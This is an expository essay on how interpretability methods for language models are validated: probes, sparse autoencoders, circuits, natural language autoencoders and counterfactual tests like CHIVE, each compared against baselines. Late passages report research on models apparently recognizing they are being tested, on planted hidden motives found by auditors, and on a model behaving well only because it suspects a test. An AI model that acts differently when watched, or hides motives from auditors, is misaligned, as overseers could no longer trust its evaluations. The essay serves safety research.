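The first set of probes predicted whether film reviews were positive. The researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probes all did much better than guessing, but at a threshold of 0.05, none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomized networks. At each layer, therefore, at least five of the 100 randomized networks did as well as the trained one.

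A randomized network can do this because it still gives each word its own vector, even if the vector is random. Suppose a sentence of n words contains word w a total of c_w times, and e_w is that word's vector. Before the first layer, and ignoring what BERT adds to mark each word's position, the average over the sentence is

(1/n) Σ_w c_w e_w

A linear probe with weights u turns this into

(1/n) Σ_w c_w (u·e_w)

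so it effectively gives each word a score and averages the scores. Training the probe can make the score for "wonderful" positive and the score for "dull" negative, and the network doesn't have to know anything about sentiment. Random layers scramble the vectors, but evidently leave enough of this information for a probe to find.

The part-of-speech probes predicted whether single words in 500 sentences were nouns, verbs or other parts of speech. Their accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, which fits earlier research. Accuracy was significantly higher than in the randomized networks only in these middle layers, and the margin was much smaller than the margin over a baseline that always guesses the most common part of speech.

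The third experiment followed earlier work that had used probes to argue that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers gave place names to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained probes to predict their latitude and longitude. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. This time they kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the layers after them.

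The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so much of the "map" was present before the first layer. This may be partly because place names often hint at a region or a language. After the embeddings had passed through all the random layers, the R² was about 0.38. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was statistically very clear, at around 25 on the paper's Z scale of effect size.

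The comparison with randomized layers doesn't quite confirm the paper's claim that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in the embeddings, because random layers lose information. A network whose layers passed the embeddings on unchanged would score about 0.45 at the end, above the average of 0.38, without having learned anything more about geography. To show that the layers add something, the final layer also has to score higher than the embeddings.

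### Why a tie does not show that information is absent

BERT's activations in the first experiment do contain information about sentiment, since the probes predicted it well above chance. But probes on the randomized networks did equally well, so the probe's score gives no good reason to think that training put the information there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech, since much of that information is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. A network might still make heavy use of information that came from its input.

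Comparing trained networks with randomized ones helps show whether the trained layers compute information that the words alone don't provide, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given context.

A tie between the trained and randomized networks is also weak evidence that the layers learned nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the test gives a non-significant result for 95% of layers that add nothing and 60% of layers that add a little. A non-significant result then favours the hypothesis that a layer adds nothing by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. In the sentiment experiment, the gap between the two networks grew steadily in the later layers, so a larger sample of sentences might well have shown a significant difference there.

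A better task would be one that can't be solved from the individual words alone. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so averaging their embeddings gives the same vector for both. A probe that could identify who was bitten would have to rely on how the network processes word order. Randomized networks would still be a necessary comparison, since they might preserve some information about order too.

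### Sparse autoencoders trained on randomized language models

A sparse autoencoder can learn tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability scores. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words related to storage containers". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature's score.

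Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on what the language model has learned. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained sparse autoencoders on the trained network, its untrained starting weights, and two randomized versions. In both randomized versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, but in one of them they kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they also used the trained network with each word's embedding replaced by fresh noise every time the word occurred.

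In the control, the descriptions predicted a feature's activity little better than chance. The randomized networks scored far closer to the trained network than to the control. For the largest model, the scores of trained and randomized networks overlapped, but the gap was wider for small models. Earlier research on single-layer language models had found that the scores separated trained from random networks.

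Features that follow a single word help to explain the high scores. A feature that is active only on the word "lock" is very easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues measured how concentrated each feature was by its token entropy,

H = −Σ_w p_w log₂ p_w

where p_w is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word w. (Strictly, these are tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.) A feature that is active only on one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits.

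| Network | Automated interpretability score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Randomized | Often similar to the trained network | Usually lower |
| Trained, with fresh noise for each word | Near chance | High throughout |

Neither measure is enough alone, because the interpretability score often fails to separate the trained network from the randomized ones, and entropy is high for both the trained network and the noise. Only the trained network combines high scores with high entropy in its later layers. Heap and colleagues present entropy as only a first step towards measuring how abstract a feature is.

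They also offer a reason why a random network leaves anything for an autoencoder to find. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is a combination of new directions with the same sparse z. One random layer therefore preserves the structure that an autoencoder looks for. In their toy experiments, random networks with non-linear layers seemed to add some sparse structure as well, but the experiments don't settle which effect matters more in a language model.

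On this account the autoencoder may be describing the random network correctly, because such a network mostly passes on which word it received. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and they don't claim that autoencoders trained on real models find nothing more. Their result is a reason not to use a high average score as evidence that the features come from learned computation.

### Measures that do separate the two

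In *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B, using more kinds of score. They trained one set of autoencoders on the finished model and another on its starting weights.

| Measure | What it measures | Which network's autoencoders scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a few features identify a labelled concept, such as a profession | Trained, clearly |
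| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue | Trained, clearly |
| KL divergence score | How well the autoencoder's copy of the activations preserves the network's output | Trained, clearly |
| Automated interpretability | How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | Trained, slightly |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the features for one class harms only that class's probe | Randomized |

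The test of spurious correlations shows what some of these scores involve. Researchers train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it partly learns to use gender. They then remove the features most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best achievable accuracy − accuracy before)

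so it would be 1 if removing those features fixed the problem completely. A feature that follows a single word would probably not achieve much here, because a biography indicates gender in many different words.

The slight difference in automated interpretability broadly agrees with Heap and colleagues, although the two groups scored the descriptions differently. The clear differences are harder to interpret. A probe trained directly on the activations was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so some of the gap in sparse probing exists without an autoencoder. The gap may show that the trained network contains more information about professions, rather than that its autoencoder is good at isolating them. The random model's predictions are also nearly random, so its autoencoder has little to preserve in the test of outputs.

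Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the one score that favoured the random model. The score depends on how far each probe's accuracy falls, and the random model's probes started from a much lower accuracy. The random model may also have scored higher because features tied to single words overlap less between classes, so removing one class's features does not affect the others. Whatever the reason, a researcher who saw only this score would rank the random model's features above the trained model's.

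### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

The autoencoder's own weights might not need to learn much either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder's training. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

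They report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on standard measures, but the match is close mainly for the soft-frozen version. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, one type of autoencoder reproduced 85% of the variance in the activations when fully trained, 79% when soft-frozen, and about 60% with a fixed decoder or encoder. Another type had an average interpretability score of 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 when soft-frozen, but with a fixed encoder only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

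The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A direction v that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point u can still put the rest of its length into any direction t at right angles to u:

v = 0.8u + 0.6t

Its cosine with t is then 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen version can still learn a lot. Its results show that good scores don't require a direction to move far from where it started, but they don't show that random directions would do as well.

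The fully fixed versions are a better baseline, and they still do surprisingly well on some tests. When Korznikov and colleagues allowed only one feature to identify a concept, an autoencoder with a fixed random decoder was 70% accurate, the same as the fully trained one. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some are bound to line up with the concept by chance. In another test, they edited features to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still treating its language as French. The fully trained autoencoder scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and the one with a fixed decoder scored about 0.57 to 0.62. That test favours the trained autoencoder, but without the baseline, a researcher might have taken a score of 0.6 as evidence that the features were real.

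They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. The reconstruction score therefore didn't help show which autoencoder had found more of the true features.

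### Whether the same features come back

Researchers can also compare sparse autoencoders across repeated training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 of them on the same GPT-2 layer and data, changing only the random starting weights. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In the main setting, about half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

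They then repeated the analysis on a randomly initialized GPT-2. The share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds, and most features were unstable. Automated interpretability scores could still be high for the random model. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which the interpretability score did not reliably do.

This is a little surprising if features from random networks mostly respond to single words, since the same words occur in every run. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders had too few features to give each token its own. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while each of these autoencoders had 16,384 features, so different runs may have learned features for different tokens or different mixtures of them.

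Stability should not be a test of whether a feature is real. An edge detector also produces the same output every time, and a feature could reappear because a pattern is common in the training text. Unstable features are not all noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual directions changed from run to run, but the unstable features together covered much the same region of the activation space. They built artificial data in which some true features shared a two-dimensional plane, and autoencoders found the plane but described it with different directions each time. This is an identifiability problem, because many sets of directions describe the same plane equally well.

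Removing unstable features also did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those are rarely active. This is better evidence that the stable features matter than stability alone, because it comes from intervening on the language model, not just comparing autoencoders.

### Testing circuits against random circuits

Circuits are supported by interventions, but their scores, like those of probes and features, mean little without something to compare them with. One such score is how well a circuit reproduces the full network's output with everything else removed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents statistical tests for three properties a circuit should have: it preserves the network's behaviour, the behaviour depends on it and not on the rest of the network,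 and it contains no unnecessary parts. Some of these tests compare the proposed circuit with randomly chosen circuits in the same network.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand had the expected properties, which shows that the tests give the right answer when the answer is known. The circuits discovered in trained language models had these properties to varying degrees.

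Beating random circuits is still a fairly low standard. Keeping only a small random part of a network will usually destroy its behaviour, so nearly any sensible circuit should do better. The comparison is also uneven, because the proposed circuit came from a search through many candidates and the random ones did not. The same search on a randomized network might find a subset that reproduces that network's meaningless outputs and also beats random subsets. The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* avoids this problem by repeating the whole search on each randomized network. Researchers would learn more from running both comparisons, because they test against different rival hypotheses.

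### Alignments that fit any network

Researchers also use interchange interventions, which swap part of the activations between two inputs, to look for a proposed algorithm in a network. A variable in the algorithm may not correspond to a single neuron, so they use an alignment map, a function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. One or more of these coordinates stand for the variable. Researchers swap those coordinates, apply the inverse map and run the rest of the network.

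*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also tests randomly initialized language models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". These models can't do the task, but the alignments still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

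A random network usually has different activations for different sentences, so a flexible map can compute from them which name should come next, even if the network itself does not. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network output that name. If a map can do this with nearly any network, perfect accuracy is about as likely when the network does not run this algorithm as when it does, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

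Most researchers use linear maps, which are much less able to match an algorithm to a network that doesn't run it. This restriction is sensible, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly. A network that stored them differently would fail the test even if it ran the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm to a network is uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information. Probes raise the same difficulty, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. In both cases, researchers can apply equally powerful maps or probes to randomized networks and report how much better the trained network does.

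### The subspace illusion

Even a linear intervention on a trained network can mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that copying the activations along one direction from one input to another can change the output as hoped by switching on a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Three numbers are enough to show how this happens. Suppose a network turns an input x into the activations

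h = (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

and its output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and it gets there through h₃. The first activation also equals x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Now take the input x = 1 and copy activations from a run with x = 3:

| What the researcher copies | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
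| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Copying the halfway direction works as well as copying h₃, but only because it uses information from h₁, which the output ignores, to set h₂ to 1, a value h₂ never has in normal use. Someone who tried only that would wrongly conclude that the network stores its input in the halfway direction. Copying h₁ and h₂ separately reveals the mistake, because neither has any effect.

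Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, in the task with Mary and John and in factual recall. They include a case in which this kind of intervention finds the right direction, but they want further evidence before anyone concludes that the network uses the direction the intervention identifies.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it would include some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. They may be right about the definition and about how common illusions are, but the small network still shows that a successful swap is compatible with two accounts of where the information is. A randomized network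 wouldn't help to choose between those accounts, because both describe how a working network produces its output.

### What each comparison can tell apart

A difference in any of these comparisons excludes one rival hypothesis and leaves others that would have produced the same difference.

| Comparison | What a clear difference excludes | A rival that it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network and one with all its weights randomized | The score needs only the input and the architecture | The word embeddings account for the whole difference |
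| Trained network and one with only its later layers randomized | Any layers would give this score with these embeddings | The trained layers pass information on, while random layers lose some of it |
| Trained autoencoder and one with fixed random parts | Any large enough set of features would do as well | The features describe patterns in the text, not steps in the network's computation |
| Autoencoders from different random starts | The feature is an accident of one training run | The feature is reproducible, but the network doesn't use it |
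| Proposed circuit and random circuits | Most circuits of this size would do as well | A different circuit also reproduces the behaviour |
| Alignment on a trained and a randomized network | The alignment map does all the work by itself | The network runs another algorithm that passes the same swaps |

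## Explanations written in words

The reasons a language model gives for its choices usually sound sensible. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe asking Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in the reasoning it wrote beforehand, it mentioned that the show "was a big hit". The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it only 4 times in 30, about as often as if it had chosen two shows at random.

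The explanation would probably have read the same whether fame or list position was responsible, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is probably close to 1. People often choose a show because it is popular and rarely admit to choosing it because it came first, so a model trained on human writing will tend to mention popularity either way.

A bad saliency map sometimes marks something absurd, which makes people suspicious, but the mistakes that language models and people make about themselves seldom look absurd. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers secretly switched the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong only because they had a separate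 record of the choice.

### Rivals to a written explanation

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers too often treat a language model's good predictions and plausible reasons as evidence that it has explained human decisions. A model may predict a decision and write a plausible reason for it without identifying what produced the decision.

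Suppose a woman has just received $100 and refuses to bet it on a coin toss that would either add $110 or take the $100 away. A model predicts the refusal and writes that she minds losing money more than she enjoys winning it. But she may just dislike uncertainty about how much she ends up with. We could instead offer her a choice between $100 and a coin toss that pays $210 or nothing. The final amounts are the same, but she would not be risking money she already has. She should be more willing to gamble if the model's explanation is right, and refuse again if she dislikes the uncertainty.

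Wang lists five weaker rivals that could pass many current tests, and suggests checks that pair up with them roughly as follows:

| Rival | How it produces a convincing account | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor alone | It has learned which bets people refuse, but not why | Choices change as the account implies when researchers change the supposed cause |
| A predictor joined to a narrator | One process predicts the choice and another writes a reason to fit | The account does better than reasons an unconnected model writes for the same choices |
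| Reasons written after the decision is known | The text justifies whatever decision it is given | The account holds up when researchers withhold or swap the decision |
| Retrieved theory | The text repeats familiar psychology | The account correctly describes simulated people whose decision rule the researchers chose |
| Text selected because judges like it | Training or selection favours persuasive writing | The account agrees with independent measurements, such as where people looked |

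The swap is easy to try by telling the model that the woman took the bet. If the model then writes an equally convincing account of how the larger prize attracted her, its reasons add no information beyond the decision itself.

Wang makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. Wang accepts that no study can exclude every rival hypothesis, and asks researchers to deal with the ones their own design makes likely. Some people would reply that human accounts of decisions are unreliable too. Wang answers that this is why psychologists check such accounts against other evidence.

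The same rival hypotheses apply when a model explains its own answers, but they are easier to test than with people, because researchers can rerun a model on a changed prompt as often as they like. Karvonen and colleagues tested models by adding cues to prompts. In one task, users added their own opinion to a post asking whether the writer had behaved badly. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The researchers sampled answers with and without the cue to see whether it made a difference.

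The researchers then asked Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, why it had given its answers. They also asked an outside narrator, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to explain Qwen's answers from the transcript alone. Finally, they tested a version of the Qwen model trained on explanations from experiments on its own behaviour. Each row of the table covers 150 answers that the cue changed and 150 that it did not. The likelihood ratio is calculated from the published rates and applies to an explanation that credits the cue.

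| Task | Explainer | Credited the cue when it mattered | Credited the cue when it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's opinion | Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| User's opinion | Qwen | 0% | 0% | None |
| User's opinion | Qwen after training | 61% | 31% | 2.0 |
| Multiple choice | Opus 4.8 | 91% | 36% | 2.5 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 38% | 3% | About 13 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen after training | 70% | 29% | 2.4 |

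Opus always blamed the user's opinion, so its explanations on that task are no evidence at all, although each one probably reads well. Training made the Qwen model slightly more accurate overall on the multiple-choice questions. But it also made the model credit the cue much more freely, so a single mention of the cue became weaker evidence than before. (The figure of 13 is rough, because 3% is only four or five answers.)

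### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers have also tried to translate a model's activations into words, without relying on what the model chooses to write about itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a system that resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses English text in place of a list of features. It works in four steps:

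1. The researchers run the target model on some text and record its activation h at one word, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of the vector for a word and writes a description z.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces an estimate of the activation, R(z).
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − R(z)‖², and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

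They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

If both copies start this training unprepared, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train them on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each recorded word. This warm start brings the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries.

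Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), described the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". In the more careful technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the error does not require z to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

### Whether good reconstruction shows that a description is true

Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cat" whenever the activation represented a dog, and "dog" whenever it represented a cat. If the reconstructor had learned the same reversal, reconstruction could be perfect even though every description was wrong. The score depends on the text only through R(z), so two descriptions with the same reconstruction get the same score even if only one is true.

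*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* shows how this could happen within a single sentence. A description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. The second claim explains what the activation does, which is what people most want to know, but it could be false or missing with little effect on the score.

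*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 forum post from the MATS research programme, tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another with warm-start summaries that they had asked Claude to fill with false statements. Claude then judged what share of each autoencoder's claims about 1,000 new passages were correct.

| Warm start | Stage | Variance explained | Claims correct about the passage |
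|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | After warm start | 0.61 | 21% |
| Normal | After full training | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | After warm start | 0.33 | 0.08% |
| False statements | After full training | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Training nearly eliminated the difference in reconstruction, but the normal autoencoder still made about ten times as many correct claims. Its accuracy also fell while its reconstruction improved. A reconstruction score of about 0.7 is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of autoencoder produced a description.

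The researchers also made every summary include a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and training removed it within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor, and it takes up space in a description of limited length. The result is only partly reassuring, because training removes text because it is uninformative, not because it is false.

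The false descriptions probably worked partly because Claude usually still quoted the passage's last word correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last word, reached 0.67. This fits the argument that a small identifying detail can account for most of the score.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and larger autoencoders do better. For the one Anthropic trained on Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than that of either fully trained Qwen autoencoder.

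### The originators' defence

Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the reconstructions to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

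A rival explanation may simply be that adding anything derived from the word "mouse" makes a model more likely to write "mouse". The researchers addressed this with a prompt in which the user asked for an odd number but the system instructions rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, odd answers became much more common. Steering in a random direction had less effect.

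*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* replies that this experiment shows the activation influences the answer, but not that it is a belief about rewards. The activation could instead represent the instructions, and the same edit would then have the same effect. The objection seems right, but the experiment is still far better evidence than a reconstruction score, because it could easily have failed if the description were unrelated to the activation's role.

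Several of the other checks rule out narrower rival hypotheses. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so the two copies were probably not communicating through a code hidden in the exact wording. But a false statement can also survive translation. Deleting a single true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a single false one, though the trend was noisy. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat throughout training, whereas we would expect it to fall if the score strongly favoured true claims.

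Claims about what a model believes but doesn't say are the hardest to judge. Anthropic reports that descriptions suggesting Claude knew it was being tested appeared on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Such a description therefore has a likelihood ratio above 26 as evidence that a transcript comes from the benchmark. The rate in real coding sessions, a fairer comparison, was 2 in 50, which lowers the ratio to about 6.5.

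This difference does little to show whether Claude *believes* it is being tested or only recognizes the typical format of a benchmark problem. An activation that only registered the format would produce much the same difference, and some of the descriptions do mention the benchmark's format. The researchers also found that making test prompts more realistic reduces the signs of awareness, but this doesn't do much to separate the two explanations either, because more realistic prompts also look less like a benchmark.

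Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and using them to form hypotheses that other methods can test. They found faulty training data this way, after descriptions suggested that a model which kept answering English prompts in Russian had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that independent tests are least available for hidden motives and deception, where people most want to use the tool. It suggests editing each claim about what an activation does, then reconstructing the activation from the edited description. If the reconstruction stays the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

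Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether the tool is needed to suggest hypotheses. They described the behaviour from four of the originators' case studies to two older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour and model, the cause that the autoencoder had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have helped the models. But if plausible hypotheses are this easy to generate, it is harder to find out which one is true.

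### Judging an explanation by the predictions it allows

Counterfactual simulatability tests a written explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model does on changed inputs, not by whether it sounds right. The explanation's value under this test is how much better that person predicts than someone who has the same information except for the explanation.

An early benchmark, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), produced discouraging results. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, and recorded how likely two small language models were to answer yes. GPT-4 then predicted the models' answers to new questions after seeing ten similar questions with their answers. In some conditions, it also saw those ten answers explained by the tested model's own written reasons, contrasting examples, attention scores or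 Integrated Gradients.

On average across topics, none of the four methods did better than showing no explanations. Results on individual topics were mixed. For one model, written reasons reduced the prediction error from 0.09 to 0.07 on questions about who was at fault in a personal dispute, but raised it from 0.08 to 0.11 on moral dilemmas.

This result would mean little if GPT-4 couldn't use explanations at all, so Mills and colleagues also gave it explanations they knew to be correct. Its predictions improved, which shows that the test could detect a good explanation. The models and methods are now old, so the benchmark shows little about current ones.

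### CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to run such tests on behaviour that nobody had planted. For the main evaluation, they took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviours and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect each one. It then tried about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling 30 new responses for each edit. Another model answered the question for every response. Opus judged how well the experiments supported the proposed explanation, and the researchers kept only the investigations that scored well.

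In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. It got the range of possible outputs wrong in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters a and b reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the original names had apparently caused them.

The researchers scored predictors only on the measured effects of edits and did not treat Opus's explanations as the truth. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. The false items come from edits that Opus had selected as worth trying, so they are not obviously wrong. After filtering, 1,294 items about Gemma remained.

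A predictor read the transcript and gave the probability that each claim was true. In the comparison conditions, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the probability that a predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

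| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help Opus on a second target model, or when Opus could make more tool calls.

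The descriptions from the natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Only 3 of the 479 true claims examined had a description stating that one caused the other. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so a clue on its own has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. But adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by just 0.001, because they mostly repeated evidence already included in it, as the repeated X-ray maps did.

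Some descriptions were misleading. Gemma once filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, which led to the wrong prediction that changing the default would make no difference.

Researchers can't show that a tool is useful if the transcript alone already allows the best predictions possible without running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know this upper limit. When they trained two other models directly on the outcomes of such experiments, both scored within 0.03 of Opus reading the transcript. That may mean there was little room for improvement, although the transcript-only score is well short of perfect.

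The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in models. In Anthropic's version of this exercise, auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without one. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that isn't in the prompt, whereas in CHIVE the cause is a visible part of the prompt and the predictor has to work out which part matters.

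*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the study's forum version, includes a comment by Samuel Marks, one of the researchers. He calls the study a fair test and a reason to think less of the tools, but says it didn't test them where he expected most from them, in cases where behaviour alone can't settle the question, such as a model that behaves well only because it silently suspects a test. The forum version concludes that causal claims based on these tools, including many that sound like descriptions of belief, are only suggestive until someone tests them by intervention. For example, saying that a model "viewed" a forbidden shortcut as legitimate is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have taken the shortcut without that view.

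### Help that comes from general information

An explanation may also improve predictions of a model's answers without identifying what caused them. Suppose a model usually answers calculus questions correctly. A short calculus lesson would help someone predict its answers, even if the lesson's writer knew nothing about the model. Mills and colleagues used this example to justify asking only questions without an objectively correct answer. They also tested on phrases missing from the earlier questions, so that copying the answer to a similar question would help less. They never showed the predictor an explanation of the answer it had to predict, because that explanation can reveal the answer.

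CHIVE compares each tool with the transcript alone to control for general information, so a tool gets no credit for repeating what the predictor can already read. An investigation can also supply true and false claims about the same behaviour. Knowing that Gemma tends to misread code doesn't help decide which edit will fix the mistake.

The study also shows why the choice of predictor matters. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models of varying ability. The explanations helped the weak predictors and harmed the strong ones, so a researcher who had used only a weak predictor would have reported a success. The weak predictors may have learned things from the explanations that the strong ones could already see in the transcript, leaving the strong ones with only the confident and often wrong details.

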